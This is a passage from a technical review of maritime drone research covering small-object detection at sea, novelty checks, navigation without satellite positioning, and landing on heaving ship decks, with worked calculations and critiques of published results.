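Objects at sea often look tiny because drones fly high to search a large area. From 100 m, a downward camera with a 65-degree field of view covers a strip of water 127 m wide. In a 4K image, which is 3,840 pixels wide, a swimmer's head 25 cm across spans about 8 pixels. Many detectors shrink the image to 640 pixels to save computing time, which leaves just over one pixel for the head. Apparent size also varies with altitude, so the same boat looks 52 times as long from 5 m as from 260 m.

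Glint and foam make bright patches that a detector can mistake for objects, while waves hide real ones. Only a swimmer's head and shoulders may be visible, and those may disappear for a second at a time. Kiefer, Kristan and colleagues (2022), in *1st Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2023*, write that the water surface looks uniform but differs drastically from one body of water to another, so images from one bay may not represent the next one well.

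Open water also has few background cues. Over a city, a small upright shape on a pavement is probably a pedestrian, and a parked car next to it gives the scale. A dark speck on the sea could be a person's head, a buoy or a piece of driftwood, and there is nothing nearby to judge its size by.

Flight adds motion blur. A drone moving at 10 m/s travels 1 m during a 100-millisecond exposure, which a camera may need in poor light. Ning and Vandewalle (2026), in *Event-Based Person Detection for Maritime UAV Search*, simulated such exposures by averaging successive moments of drone video. For the better of their two ordinary camera detectors, mAP for people fell from 15.6 percent on the original images to 14.3 percent with a 50-millisecond exposure, 9.4 percent with 100 milliseconds and 4.8 percent with 200. Each detector had trained on images with the same blur, so the loss probably comes from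 missing image detail, which more training on blurred images would not restore.

As a remedy, Ning and Vandewalle propose an event camera, in which each pixel reports a change in brightness as soon as it happens. Their event-based detector also scored 15.6 percent and took about 136 milliseconds per sample on a small onboard computer. But its data came from a simulator that used the original, unblurred video and left out sensor noise, so the test did not reproduce the poor light that makes long exposures necessary. When they dimmed the video to a quarter of its brightness, the event-based detector scored 13.7 percent and the better camera detector scored 15.3 percent. The detector still needs to be tested with a real event camera at dusk.

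### SeaDronesSee and the early gap

Varga, Kiefer and colleagues (2021) made *SeaDronesSee*, the first large public collection of drone images of swimmers in open water, because most labelled drone images showed land, especially traffic. They recorded more than 20 volunteers with several drones and cameras, from altitudes of 5 to 260 m and at angles from horizontal to straight down. The labels distinguish people in the water from people on boats and, in both groups, those with life jackets from those without. They also mark boats and loose life jackets.

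The collection is known for its size, over 54,000 frames and 400,000 labelled instances. Those totals come from 22 video clips for testing software that tracks objects over time, and a swimmer visible in 1,000 frames counts as 1,000 instances. The detection test has 5,630 images, 2,975 of them for training.

The best of six detectors reached a mAP of 30.4 percent and an AP50 of 54.7 percent. Its AP50 was 96.7 percent for boats and 78.1 percent for swimmers without life jackets, but only 0.6 percent for loose life jackets, which were rare and easy to confuse with people wearing them. Since the overall AP50 weights every class equally, leaving out loose life jackets would raise it from 54.7 to 65.5 percent.

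These scores also come from familiar conditions. Varga and colleagues split each video into three parts, one each for training, tuning and testing. A test image can therefore show the same swimmers, boat and light as the training images, which makes the test much easier than one on a new stretch of sea.

According to Kiefer and colleagues, the best published detector had reached 36 percent mAP on SeaDronesSee by late 2022, while the best on COCO exceeded 60 percent. They attribute the difference to lighting, reflections, changes of altitude and angle, and small, partly submerged objects. The comparison is now mainly of historical interest, and it does not measure how much accuracy a detector loses when it moves from land to sea, because the two scores belong to different networks trained on different datasets to detect different objects. Measuring that loss requires testing the same detector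 on both land and sea images.

In the challenge that Kiefer and colleagues organised that year, the winning entry among 18 teams reached a mAP of 62 percent and an AP50 of 91 percent. The organisers had enlarged the dataset to 14,227 images and dropped the separate classes for people on boats, which earlier detectors had handled poorly. The rise from 36 to 62 percent within months therefore reflects both better software and a different test, and does not show that detectors had matched their performance on COCO. The winning detector processed only one image per second on a data-centre processor, so a small drone could not have run it in flight.

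### The later maritime challenges

The next challenge tested tracking from drones, in which software must find each object and recognise it again in later frames. *2nd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2024* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2023) reports that the winning system found 87 percent of the labelled appearances, and that 90 percent of its detections were correct. The winning system used the drone's recorded altitude and camera angle to help tell similar boats apart. The third-placed system sometimes lost a swimmer when the drone turned suddenly, then treated the same person as someone new, which could lead a rescue crew to count one person as two.

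More recent results concern other vehicles. *3rd Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi) 2025* (Kiefer, Žust and colleagues, 2025) covers challenges for crewless boats and underwater vehicles, and reports that the best system for detecting buoys reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 32 percent. None of the workshop's five challenges in 2026 was specifically for drones.

Small objects are hard to detect from boats as well as from drones. *4th Workshop on Maritime Computer Vision (MaCVi)* (Kiefer, Augustin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a challenge to detect vessels and navigational objects in thermal images for crewless boats. The winner reached a mean average precision (mAP) of 48.7 percent, compared with 31.4 percent for the organisers' standard detector. About 63 percent of the labelled objects were smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, and small objects remained the main weakness of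 every leading system.

The winner of that challenge combined six detectors and took about 100 seconds per image, while the standard detector handled about 32 images a second. The third-placed team gained 2.7 percentage points by correcting inconsistent labels on wind turbines, more than any other single technique added. Labeling errors can therefore account for part of a low score.

### From land images to sea images

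There seems to be no published test of a detector trained on drone images of land, such as the street scenes in the large VisDrone collection, and then run on images of the sea without further training. One entrant in the first maritime challenge trained on VisDrone and then on sea images. It came eleventh, but it used a different network from the entrants above it, so its rank is weak evidence about whether the land images helped.

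In *Comprehensive Analysis of the Object Detection Pipeline on UAVs*, Varga, Koch and Zell (2022) trained the same types of detector separately on VisDrone and SeaDronesSee, with and without colour. Removing colour made little difference over streets, since a car can be any colour and its shape matters more. At sea, it lowered every detector's score, because the background is always some mixture of blue and green and anything else stands out. A detector trained only over streets may therefore learn to ignore colour, the cue it would need most over water. This is an inference, because the experiment did not test detectors trained on one dataset on the other.

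*MOBDrone* comes closest to a direct test. Cafarelli and colleagues took nine detectors trained on COCO's everyday photographs and, without further training on sea images, ran them on 126,170 drone images from a beach near Pisa. Two professional divers played the people overboard, sometimes swimming or waving and sometimes floating as if unconscious. The best detector, VarifocalNet, scored a mAP of 14.4 percent and an AP50 of 37.8 percent for people, while the weakest had an AP50 of about 1 percent. Rocks often caused false alarms.

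VarifocalNet's scores changed sharply with altitude.

| Altitude | Video clips | AP50 for people |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1 | 97.3% |
| 20 m | 6 | 77.1% |
| 30 m | 15 | 40.0% |
| 40 m | 13 | 54.0% |
| 50 m | 16 | 24.1% |
| 60 m | 15 | 20.5% |

At 10 m, a detector that had never trained on drone images of the sea found almost everyone, so water in the background was not enough to make it fail. At 60 m, where a person covers one thirty-sixth as many pixels, it missed most people. This suggests that size was the main cause, but the 10 m result comes from a single clip, and the detector scored higher at 40 m than at 30 m, so the clips must have differed in other ways too. The viewpoint also differed from that of the COCO training photographs, which are rarely taken from straight above. The test therefore measures the combined effect of moving from everyday photographs to aerial images of the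 sea, and the loss due to the sea alone cannot be separated out.

Ning and Vandewalle trained their detectors on the same footage and tested them on separate recordings. Their best mAP for people was 15.6 percent, barely above the 14.4 percent that VarifocalNet reached without any sea training. The two figures can't show how much sea training helps, because Ning and Vandewalle trained their detectors from scratch, shrank the images to a third of their width, and tested on only five recordings, while VarifocalNet had already been trained on COCO and was tested on the whole collection. A fair comparison would train one detector on land images and another on sea images from similar altitudes, then score both on the same new sea recordings.

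Even within one kind of environment, transfer can go wrong in ways that are hard to predict. *FlyAwareV2* (2025), a study of drone images of cities, found that unlabelled real images helped models trained on synthetic ones in every kind of weather. *Learning with Weak Annotations for Robust Maritime Obstacle Detection* (2022) reports the opposite for crewless boats. Software trained on images from a small boat had to find obstacles in images taken mostly from the shore, and it performed 19 percentage points worse with a method meant to adapt it to the new images than without it.

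### Training on a simulated sea

Labelled sea images are scarce, so some developers generate them. *SeaDroneSim* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulator that renders aerial views of an object on water and labels the object automatically. The researchers used the BlueROV, a small underwater vehicle for which they had an accurate three-dimensional model. They trained a detector only on synthetic images and tested it on 2,000 real drone frames from a park in Maryland.

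The detector trained on synthetic images scored at least 95 percent on new synthetic images. On the real frames, its best version reached a mAP of 71 percent and an AP50 of 96 percent, so it found nearly every vehicle but often drew the box imprecisely. A detector trained on real images did somewhat better, with a mAP of 77.6 percent.

The choice of synthetic images mattered more than their number. A detector trained on 308 images of brown water, the colour at the test site, scored 58.9 percent. Adding 137 images of green water raised the score to 71 percent, which fits the premise of domain randomization that varied training images help. With 2,500 images of brown water alone, the score fell to 45.4 percent, and Lin and colleagues suspect that the network had learned the simulator's peculiarities. Simulated altitude had an even larger effect. Training on views from 10 m gave 58.4 percent,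 but views from 50 m gave only 6.9 percent, presumably because the vehicle looked much smaller in them than in the real frames.

The 71 percent is probably a little too high, because it is the best result from several versions compared on the same real frames. A more serious limitation is that the test used only one object at one site. A BlueROV is rigid, while a swimmer changes shape with every stroke and may be mostly under water. The example drone's developers could reasonably try this method for buoys or service boats, but the result gives little evidence of how well it would work for people.

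### Adjusting the image to the altitude

A drone usually knows how high it is flying, so its software can work out how large a person should appear. Ahmed and Pizarro (2025), in *Maritime Small Object Detection from UAVs using Deep Learning*, use this to decide how much detail to keep. The image must be at least this many pixels wide:

width in pixels = 2h × tan(φ/2) × √(pixels needed ÷ area of the object)

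From altitude h, a camera with field of view φ sees a stretch of water 2h × tan(φ/2) wide. Assuming that a person covers 0.48 m² and must fill at least 80 pixels, a 65-degree camera at 60 m needs an image about 986 pixels wide. If the detector shrinks that image to 640 pixels wide, the person fills only about 34 pixels.

The software therefore scales each image according to altitude, cuts it into overlapping tiles 640 pixels wide, and runs the detector on each tile. Images taken from low altitude need one tile, and the number increases with altitude. Ahmed and Pizarro compared this method with shrinking the whole image and with cutting every image into tiles without scaling it.

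| Method | mAP | AP50, small objects | AP50, medium objects | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole image shrunk | 16% | 34% | 88% | 7.0 |
| Tiles at original size | 34% | 42% | 75% | 0.6 |
| Tiles scaled by altitude | 27% | 47% | 73% | 1.9 |

The method found small objects best and ran three times as fast as ordinary tiling. The paper reports a 38 percent improvement for small objects, which is a relative rise from 34 to 47 percent. But the detector did worse on medium-sized objects. The SeaDronesSee test labels are secret, so Ahmed and Pizarro made their own test set from the public images, and their scores are not comparable with those in the challenges.

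The assumed area of 0.48 m² is that of a body 1.6 m long lying at the surface. If only 0.1 m² of an upright swimmer is above water, the image would have to be 2.2 times as wide in pixels for the swimmer to cover the same 80 pixels. An operator looking for people in the water should probably assume 0.1 m² and accept a slower search.

### Checking whether a scene is unfamiliar

If no test covers the water below, it would help to know when the detector's training no longer applies. Out-of-distribution detection tries to supply that warning. A simple version uses the network's own confidence. A classifier first gives each class a raw score z, then converts the scores into confidences that add up to one:

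confidence in class i = e^(zᵢ) ÷ (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + …)

If the raw scores for person, boat and buoy are 5, 2 and 1, the confidence in "person" is 94 percent. If the scores are 2, 1.5 and 1, the highest confidence is 51 percent, and a check with a threshold of 70 percent would flag the image as unfamiliar. The check needs no extra network and almost no computing time.

However, the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A patch of glitter that resembles none of the classes might score −3, −6 and −7, and the network would again give "person" a confidence of 94 percent. The check also fails when a detector misses a swimmer completely, because the network returns no box and therefore no confidence value to examine.

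A second method looks inside the network. Before it produces an answer, the network reduces each image to a list of numbers called features, and similar images tend to have similar features. An engineer records the features of the training images, then measures how far a new image lies from them:

distance² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the new image's list of features, μ is the training average, and Σ describes how much each feature normally varies and how the features vary together. If the features vary independently, the formula takes the number of standard deviations each one is from average, squares it, and adds up the results. An image that is three standard deviations from average in one feature, one in another, and average in the rest has a squared distance of 10. State estimators use much the same calculation to reject bad sensor readings.

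Feature distance can flag an image in which the detector found nothing, but the features contain only the information the network learned to keep. The results of Varga and colleagues suggest that a network trained over streets might discard most of the colour. If it does, its features for calm blue water could be close to those for smooth grey asphalt.

Both methods need a threshold, and setting it to catch more unfamiliar images also raises more false alarms. Suppose the example drone checks 10 images a second for half an hour, 18,000 in total, and the scene is unfamiliar in 90 of them. A check that catches 80 percent of those and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest would raise 72 correct warnings and 179 false ones, so a pilot would soon learn to ignore it. Requiring several flagged images in a row removes isolated false alarms, but a steady patch of glare could still cause a long series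 of them.

SeaDronesSee, MOBDrone and the maritime challenges measure how well software finds, follows or outlines objects. They do not test warnings about unfamiliar scenes, so their results cannot show how often such a check would miss an unfamiliar scene at sea or raise a false alarm. A check calibrated over the city might also flag every image offshore. Those warnings would be correct but would soon stop being useful. The operator would have to recalibrate the check with normal sea images so that it could separate ordinary waves from blinding glare.

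### Unfamiliar images and wrong answers

A more basic objection to novelty checks is that a detector can succeed on unfamiliar images and fail on familiar ones. In the *MOBDrone* footage shot at 10 m, VarifocalNet reached an AP50 of 97 percent, even though aerial views of people in the sea were unlike the everyday photographs it had trained on. A perfect novelty check would have flagged the whole clip and stopped a detector that was working well.

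Ning and Vandewalle trained and tested their detectors with the same beach, drone and divers. At the confidence threshold they chose, the better camera detector still found only 38 percent of the people. A novelty check would probably have passed most of those images as familiar, because the people were hard to see for ordinary reasons such as their small size.

A drone takes many images during a search, so a person missed in one may be found in another. If detections in five images were independent, a detector that finds 38 percent of people in each image would find 91 percent in at least one. The real figure would be lower, because a swimmer who is too small or too low in the water to detect in one image is usually still so in the next.

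An operator mostly wants to know when the detector is likely to be wrong, and altitude may be a better clue to that than novelty. For VarifocalNet, flagging every image taken from above 20 m in which the detector found nothing would have given a useful warning without any measure of unfamiliarity. An engineer can compare such a rule with an out-of-distribution check by running both on labelled sea images and counting how many of the detector's misses each one flags and how many good images each one rejects.

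## Flight tests of navigation without satellites

Recorded images can test a detector, but they are a poor test of navigation because a drone that misjudges its position flies off course, and its sensors then record a different scene. To measure this effect, researchers fly a drone without satellite positions and compare its estimated path with its actual one.

### Why satellite positioning fails

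Buildings disturb satellite signals only in cities, but deliberate interference can happen over land or water. Jamming covers the signals with noise, so the receiver can no longer determine its position. Spoofing replaces them with imitations, and the receiver may give a false position with no sign of trouble. In June 2017, receivers on about 20 ships in the Black Sea gave positions at an airport.

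A small transmitter can jam satellite navigation because the signals are so weak. A GPS signal reaches the ground at little more than 10⁻¹⁶ watts. A 1-watt jammer 10 km away, with a clear path to the drone, delivers more than 10,000 times as much, which is usually enough to overwhelm an ordinary receiver. In a city, buildings absorb much of the power from a jammer at street level, but over the sea, a jammer 10 m above the water has a clear path to a drone flying at 100 m from up to about 47 km away. The open horizon offshore improves satellite reception but also exposes the drone to distant jammers.

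The risk depends heavily on the region and can change within days, so an operator needs recent interference reports for the actual site.

Several methods can replace the satellites for a time, by measuring either movement or position.

| Method | Result | What it has to detect | Difficulty over open sea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visual-inertial odometry | Movement | Fixed texture | Moving waves, reflections |
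| Tracking the water surface | Movement | Visible waves or foam | Currents, darkness |
| Doppler lidar | Movement | A surface that returns laser light | Weak returns, currents |
| Matching height changes | Position | Buildings and trees | Neither is present |
| Matching building outlines | Position | Many buildings in varied patterns | No buildings |
| Matching the shoreline | Position | A coast with bends in it | Coast out of range |
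| Matching a magnetic map | Position | Magnetised rock | Distant rock under deep water |

### Matching height changes over an airbase

*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (Werner, Čapek and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning entry in a contest that SPRIN-D, Germany's federal innovation agency, held at the Erding airbase in Bavaria. Teams had to fly a drone 9 km past a series of flags, less than 25 m above the ground and without satellite positioning. Half an hour before the flight, they received a paper map showing the flags' positions, accurate to about 20 m. They knew the area in advance but could not survey it themselves.

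The winning drone, from the Czech Technical University in Prague, carried a lidar, cameras, an IMU and a compass. It found its position as follows:

1. Before the flight, the team converted a public laser survey into a map of heights above the ground, with one value for each 1 m square.
2. In flight, the lidar built a similar map of the drone's surroundings, 30 to 60 m across, and the software used the compass to align it with north.
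3. In both maps, the software marked only the places where the height changed by more than 5 m.
4. It slid the small map across the large one and scored how well the marks coincided at each position.
5. A particle filter, which keeps many guesses of the drone's position at once, moved every guess by the distance that VIO had measured. After every 10 m of flight it drew a new set of guesses, favouring those in high-scoring places.
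6. The software grouped the guesses into clusters and took the centre of the largest as the drone's position.

Height changes work better than heights here because the drone's altitude estimate was inaccurate. A barometer error raises or lowers the whole onboard map but leaves the step from a lawn to a roof the same. The 5 m limit removes cars, fences and bushes, which may have moved or grown since the survey. Clustering helps when places look alike, because if half the guesses lie beside one building and half beside a similar one 80 m away, their average falls between the two, where the drone almost certainly isn't.

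The score in the fourth step is

score = Σ (T − T̄)(I − Ī)

T is 1 where the onboard map has a mark and 0 elsewhere, I is defined the same way for the stored map, and T̄ and Ī are their averages over the area compared. The score is high when the marks and gaps in the two maps line up.

The errors below are root-mean-square values, a kind of average that gives large errors extra weight. "Odometry alone" means VIO with the compass.

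| Surroundings | Distance flown | Odometry alone | With map matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urban | 939 m | 31 m | 10 m |
| Urban | 1,023 m | 27 m | 6 m |
| Urban and open field | 872 m | 14 m | 11 m |
| Forest | 1,256 m | 53 m | 7 m |
| Forest | 1,371 m | 8 m | 9 m |
| Urban and open field | 939 m | 9 m | 11 m |

Map matching kept the error to about 11 m or less on every flight, however badly the odometry drifted. On the last two flights the odometry did slightly better alone, but the difference is too small to mean much. Since the rules banned satellite receivers, the team reconstructed the true paths by hand from recognisable places in the recordings, which were accurate to between 0 and 5 m. (The paper also gives identical lengths and durations for two of the flights, which may be a copying error.)

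A test flight before the contest is stronger evidence because it had a satellite reference. The team deliberately started the position estimate about 32 m from the true position. Once the lidar detected trees, the software began to correct the estimate, and by the end the error was about 4 m.

No flight came close to 9 km. Low batteries and hardware or software faults ended most of them, so the flights do not show how the method would perform over the full course. The result was still much better than those of the other eight teams. Only two of those teams flew more than 100 m autonomously, and neither reached more than two flags. Werner and colleagues say that reliable odometry was the hardest part of the contest. Their own odometry drifted sharply when the mount that protected the camera and IMU from vibration failed.

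The team had also developed the system in a simulated copy of the airbase, built from public survey data. The system's success is good evidence that the simulation was close enough to reality, but the environment shift was small.

Over open sea, with no height changes above 5 m, every position would score zero. The filter would then depend on odometry alone, as it mostly did over the airbase's open fields, but odometry would probably be less reliable over water because waves move.

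### Matching building outlines over Denver

The Czech drone began each flight near a known position. A drone that has drifted for several kilometres needs to search a much larger area. In *Large-Scale Geometric Map-Based Localization of UAVs in GNSS-Denied Urban Environments*, Terlizzi and Fathian (2026) search this larger area using the arrangement of buildings seen from about 100 m up.

A neural network marks the buildings in each image from a downward camera, and the software joins the images into one map. It then connects the centres of neighbouring buildings to form triangles. For each triangle, it records the angles, the perimeter and the average shape of the three buildings, along with the same measurements for the three adjoining triangles. It compares the resulting list of 32 numbers with lists computed in advance from Microsoft's public database of building footprints.

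Each match is a vote for a position. Wrong matches scatter across the map, while correct ones collect in the same place. The software then checks the 20 leading candidates with

score = pairs ÷ (buildings observed + buildings expected − pairs)

Suppose the drone has recorded 100 buildings and the database shows 110 that should be in view from a candidate position. If 80 can be paired one to one, the score is 80 divided by the 130 distinct buildings in the two sets, or about 0.62. A candidate position in a dense district may have a building near every recorded one, but its many unpaired buildings lower the score.

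The software found the right place for all seven recorded flights in the Denver area when it searched 254 km², and for five when it searched 452 km², an area with up to 277,000 buildings. The final errors in successful searches ranged from 4.3 to 40.7 m. A standard method that compares the appearance of drone and satellite images found the right place for five flights when the search radius was 1 km and for none when it was 6 km.

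All seven flights succeeded, but the failure rate could still be as high as 35 percent, by the same calculation as for the example drone's river flights. A consumer drone recorded the images and a separate computer processed them, so the tests did not show whether a drone could steer by the results. On one flight, the network misclassified patches of snow as buildings, which delayed a stable match.

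The method has no input over open water. A wind farm would be a poor substitute for buildings because turbines often stand in regular rows, and a regular grid produces the same triangle repeatedly. Terlizzi and Fathian found larger errors where buildings were sparse or evenly spaced. Large turbines can also stand a kilometre apart, so a downward-facing camera at 100 m would rarely capture more than one at a time.

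A wider choice of landmarks would help near the coast. Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026), in *SASGeo*, propose matching roads, railways, rivers and buildings together. They have tested the idea only on artificial maps, and they expect that open water may still provide too little information. Their rule for rejecting doubtful matches would be useful to a drone returning from sea. It accepts a position only if

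chance that it is false < cost of rejecting a good match ÷ (cost of accepting a false match + cost of rejecting a good match)

If accepting a false position is 99 times as harmful as rejecting a correct one, the drone should accept a match only when the chance of error is below 1 percent. Estimating that chance is the hard part, and the artificial tests did not include it.

### Navigating by the water surface

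Rosser and Chahl (2020), in *Bio inspired visual navigation over water*, tested an aircraft that navigated using what its camera could identify on the water, rather than looking for land, together with limited knowledge of the local environment. They had earlier developed a similar method, modelled on flying animals, for use over land. They report accurate control of the aircraft's track over the ground across "substantial distances" in flight experiments in real wind and water conditions.

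This is direct evidence that visual navigation can work over a moving surface. How widely the result applies is hard to judge, because the published summary gives no distance or error in metres and does not specify what the aircraft had to know beforehand. The aircraft must have some such knowledge, because a camera that tracks the water cannot detect a steady current.

Following a track is also easier than knowing a position. An aircraft can follow the right line across a bay and still misjudge how far it has flown. This error may be acceptable if the line ends at a long coast with recognisable features, but it is risky if the destination is a single platform.

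### Evidence from crewless boats

A boat, like a drone that looks sideways for landmarks, must infer its movement from a shore that may be far away. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* cites a test on a calm river in which a visual method's error grew from about 1 m near the shore to over 20 m towards the centre.

For *Monocular Visual Odometry for an Unmanned Sea-Surface Vehicle* (2017), Terzakis, Polvara and colleagues mounted a camera on the side of a boat on the River Tamar in England and recorded eight routes averaging about 350 m. The largest error on a route was typically 8 to 10 m and occasionally about 20 m. Before measuring these errors, the researchers used software to stretch, rotate and skew each estimated path to fit the GPS track as closely as possible, so the figures describe the shape of the path better than the error a navigator would face. A path that was 10 percent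 too long would have scored well, although a boat navigating by it would have been off by 35 m after 350 m.

Distance does affect how accurately a camera can measure movement, whatever the size of the effect on the Tamar. If a camera with a 60-degree field of view and images 800 pixels wide moves 1 m sideways, a tree 20 m away shifts by about 38 pixels and a tree 500 m away by about 1.5. A tracking error of half a pixel then changes the measured movement by about 1 percent for the near tree and 33 percent for the far one. A drone can see a more distant coast than a boat can because it flies higher, but its height does not make distant features shift more in the image.

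Filip, Lass and Medina (2024), in *Performance Evaluation of Visual and LiDAR SLAM for Inland Waterways*, tested visual and lidar navigation on Berlin's waterways. According to *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint*, two VIO programs originally designed for land or air vehicles drifted horizontally by 209 m (8.4 percent) and 55 m (2.2 percent) over 2.5 km. The first, VINS-Mono, uses one camera, and the second uses two. A second camera at a known distance from the first helps to fix the scale of the scene, which probably explains part of the difference. Filip and colleagues found that lidar, by contrast, had good horizontal accuracy but a rapidly growing vertical error.

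Matching the shoreline to a satellite map can stop this drift from growing indefinitely. The camera version in *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* did so in coastal boat tests, but its errors grew fastest beside long, straight stretches of coast. Because a straight shoreline looks the same all along its length, the system can measure the boat's distance from it but not the boat's position along it. The next bend corrects the error. Tides can also move the visible shoreline away from its mapped position, and the software classified nearby vessels as land.

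### Guiding a boat from the shoreline

Yang and colleagues avoided most of these problems by keeping their drone, a DJI Matrice 300, at one point on the coast. During a robotics competition at Yas Island in Abu Dhabi, it hovered 7.5 m up and guided a crewless boat towards a stationary vessel.

At that height, the camera's angle alone gives a poor estimate of distance. A boat 1 km away appears 0.43 degrees below the horizontal, and an error of 0.1 degrees would change the calculated distance by 200 to 300 m. The drone therefore used a laser to measure the distance to the target vessel and a radio link to measure the distance to its own boat. It combined each distance with the bearing from the camera, then sent its boat a direction to follow.

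In a separate test with a GPS reference, the average error in the boat's estimated position was 11.4 m, and 95 percent of errors were below 16 m. Converting each measurement directly into a position, without a filter to combine successive readings, gave an average error of 27.5 m. The 11.4 m average is respectable because the radio link measured distance only in steps of 10 m.

During the full mission, the estimated distance between boat and target fell from 1,388 m to 214 m. The team also deliberately interrupted the drone's view of the boat, and the camera found the boat again with a widening search. Each of these happened once, which shows that the sequence can work but not how often it would. Yang and colleagues limit their claim to stationary targets within sight of one suitable place on the coast. For the example drone, this arrangement could support work in a harbour, but a wind farm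 30 km out would need a platform or ship in place of the shore. A ship moves, and landing on one without satellite navigation is a further problem.

### Doppler lidar and magnetic maps

Doppler lidar measures speed from the change in frequency of reflected laser light:

frequency change = 2 × speed along the beam ÷ wavelength

At a common wavelength of 1.55 micrometres, a speed of 1 m/s changes the frequency by about 1.3 MHz. Three beams pointing in different directions give the aircraft's velocity in three dimensions. Unlike optical flow, the method needs no visible texture, daylight or height measurement.

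Hull, Pierrottet and Monaco (2026), in *Flight Test Results for Velocity Aided Navigation in GPS Denied Environments*, flew a lidar prototype on a helicopter. When they then removed GPS from the navigation calculation, the lidar limited the growth of inertial error during long simulated outages. Even a sensor of modest accuracy would help, since a constant speed error of 0.05 m/s adds only 30 m of position error in ten minutes.

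The published summary of the flights does not identify the surface below the helicopter, so the flights can't be counted as a test over water. Over smooth water, some beams may return nothing, as with other lidars. The beams that do return also measure the circular motion of the water, which should largely average out over a few waves, although a current would not. On physical grounds, Doppler lidar should therefore measure motion relative to the water better than an optical-flow sensor that tracks wave crests, provided enough light comes back.

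A magnetic map needs no light at all. Magnetised rock makes the Earth's field slightly stronger in some places and weaker in others, and a drone can compare its readings along a route with a stored survey. The field passes through water, but small patterns fade with distance from the rock:

remaining strength = e^(−2π × distance ÷ pattern width)

For a drone flying at 100 m, a magnetic pattern 4 km wide keeps about 85 percent of its strength over land, 79 percent over a sea 50 m deep, and less than 0.2 percent over an ocean 4 km deep. Patterns 40 km wide keep about half their strength over the deep ocean, but they give only a coarse position. Magnetic maps are therefore more promising for wind farms in shallow water than for ocean crossings, and a successful flight over land would be weak evidence that they work over deep ocean.

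The drone's own electric currents also interfere with magnetic navigation. The magnetic variations useful for navigation are often around 100 nanotesla, while a single wire carrying 10 amps produces about 10,000 nanotesla at a distance of 20 cm. A return wire beside it cancels most of that field, but the rest changes whenever the motors speed up. Results from a large aircraft with its magnetometer on a long boom may therefore not apply to a small drone with four electric motors.

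### Distance, sea state, darkness and duration

The largest gap in this evidence is the lack of tests far from shore. The boats' cameras had the banks in view, and nothing in the tests suggests that the drift rates would hold without them. If the rates from Berlin did hold over a 10 km crossing, the errors would be about 220 m with two cameras and 840 m with one. *The Coastline as a Structural Constraint* cites another boat study, made farther from sheltered shores, in which a single-camera method could measure the vessel's turns but could not track its position reliably.

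The river tests also took place on sheltered water. Rougher seas could help a drone that tracks the surface by giving it more visible detail than flat water, until spray covers the lens or the waves break too quickly to follow. A useful trial would repeat the same route in several sea states and record the error in each. Yang and colleagues call for repeated trials of this kind for their own system.

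Darkness affects some of the methods more than others. Most of the Denver flights took place near midday in clear weather, and a surface tracker needs light on the water. The SPRIN-D drone's lidar would work at night, but the odometry that tracked its position between matches relied on an ordinary camera, which needs light.

Long flights may expose errors that are too small to notice on short ones. The longest SPRIN-D flight lasted 17 minutes. A tidal current that peaks at 1 m/s can change by about 0.13 m/s in 15 minutes and 0.25 m/s in 30. A drone that measures the current before losing its satellite signal, then assumes the current stays the same, would be off by about 57 m after 15 minutes and about 230 m after 30, so it could pass the shorter test and still miss its platform on a longer flight.

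## Trials in sea wind and on moving decks

Over the city, the example drone's landing pad stays still, so the drone can line up above it and descend at a constant speed. When the drone lands on a ship at sea, the deck is moving. The ship travels forward, heaves (moves up and down), rolls from side to side and pitches (its bow and stern rise and fall in turn). Many ships have their flight deck near the stern, where pitching adds to the deck's vertical motion. If the deck is 50 m from the point about which the ship pitches, a 2-degree pitch raises or lowers it by about 1.7 m.

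Sea state is a scale from 0 to 9 for the roughness of the sea, based on significant wave height (the average height of the highest third of the waves). This height is 1.25 to 2.5 m in sea state 4 ("moderate") and 4 to 6 m in sea state 6 ("very rough"). Waves that throw a 10 m service boat about may barely move a 150 m destroyer, so a trial report needs to give the deck's motion as well as the sea state.

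In *Barrier-Shaped Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Landing on a Heaving Ship Deck*, Shankar, Prachand and colleagues (2026) describe horizontal motion as a tracking problem and heave as a timing problem. A drone can match the sideways speed it observes, but the force of touchdown depends on the deck's vertical speed at contact, which the drone cannot observe in advance. The team treated every instant of a ship's recorded heave as a possible touchdown for a drone descending at 0.5 m/s, a common autopilot setting. At half of those instants, the drone would have hit the deck at more than 0.5 m/s because the deck was rising.

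A drone is probably more likely to touch down on a rising deck than a falling one, because a rising deck closes the gap faster. If a deck heaved regularly by 0.7 m from top to bottom, with one full cycle every 7.5 seconds, about 69 percent of descents begun at random moments would end while the deck was rising.

Wind makes the last few metres harder. A stern deck often lies in the ship airwake, the turbulent air behind and around the ship's structure. Suppose a drone approaches from behind, leaning 20 degrees into the wind, and enters the sheltered air behind a hangar. With the wind gone, the same lean accelerates it forwards at about 3.6 m/s². If it takes half a second to level off, it will end up almost half a metre closer to the hangar wall and moving towards it at 1.8 m/s.

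The same deck may also be the only one in range, and every missed landing uses battery charge that the next attempt needs.

### One landing from search to touchdown

The drone first has to find the boat. *Towards UAV-USV Collaboration in Harsh Maritime Conditions Including Large Waves* (Novák, Báča and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which a crewless boat radios its satellite position and IMU readings to the drone at least ten times a second. The drone uses these to get close enough for its cameras to see a printed marker on the deck and a set of blinking ultraviolet lights, which also work in the dark. A smaller marker sits inside the printed one, so the drone can read one or the other at a range of distances.

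The drone then estimates how the deck is moving. Software calculates the deck's position and tilt from the marker's size and shape in the image, and a Kalman filter combines the result with other measurements. Gamagedara, Lee and Snyder report in *Delayed Kalman Filter for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight in Ocean Environments* that image processing caused a delay of about half a second on their drone's computer, during which a deck moving at 1 m/s would travel half a metre. Their filter stores recent IMU readings, applies each late camera result to the estimate from half a second earlier, and recalculates forward to the present. This accounts for the drone's motion during the delay but not for the deck's.

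To cover the deck's motion, Novák and colleagues predict it. They treat the waves as a sum of damped oscillators, each of which follows

acceleration = −ω₀² × displacement − 2λω₀ × velocity

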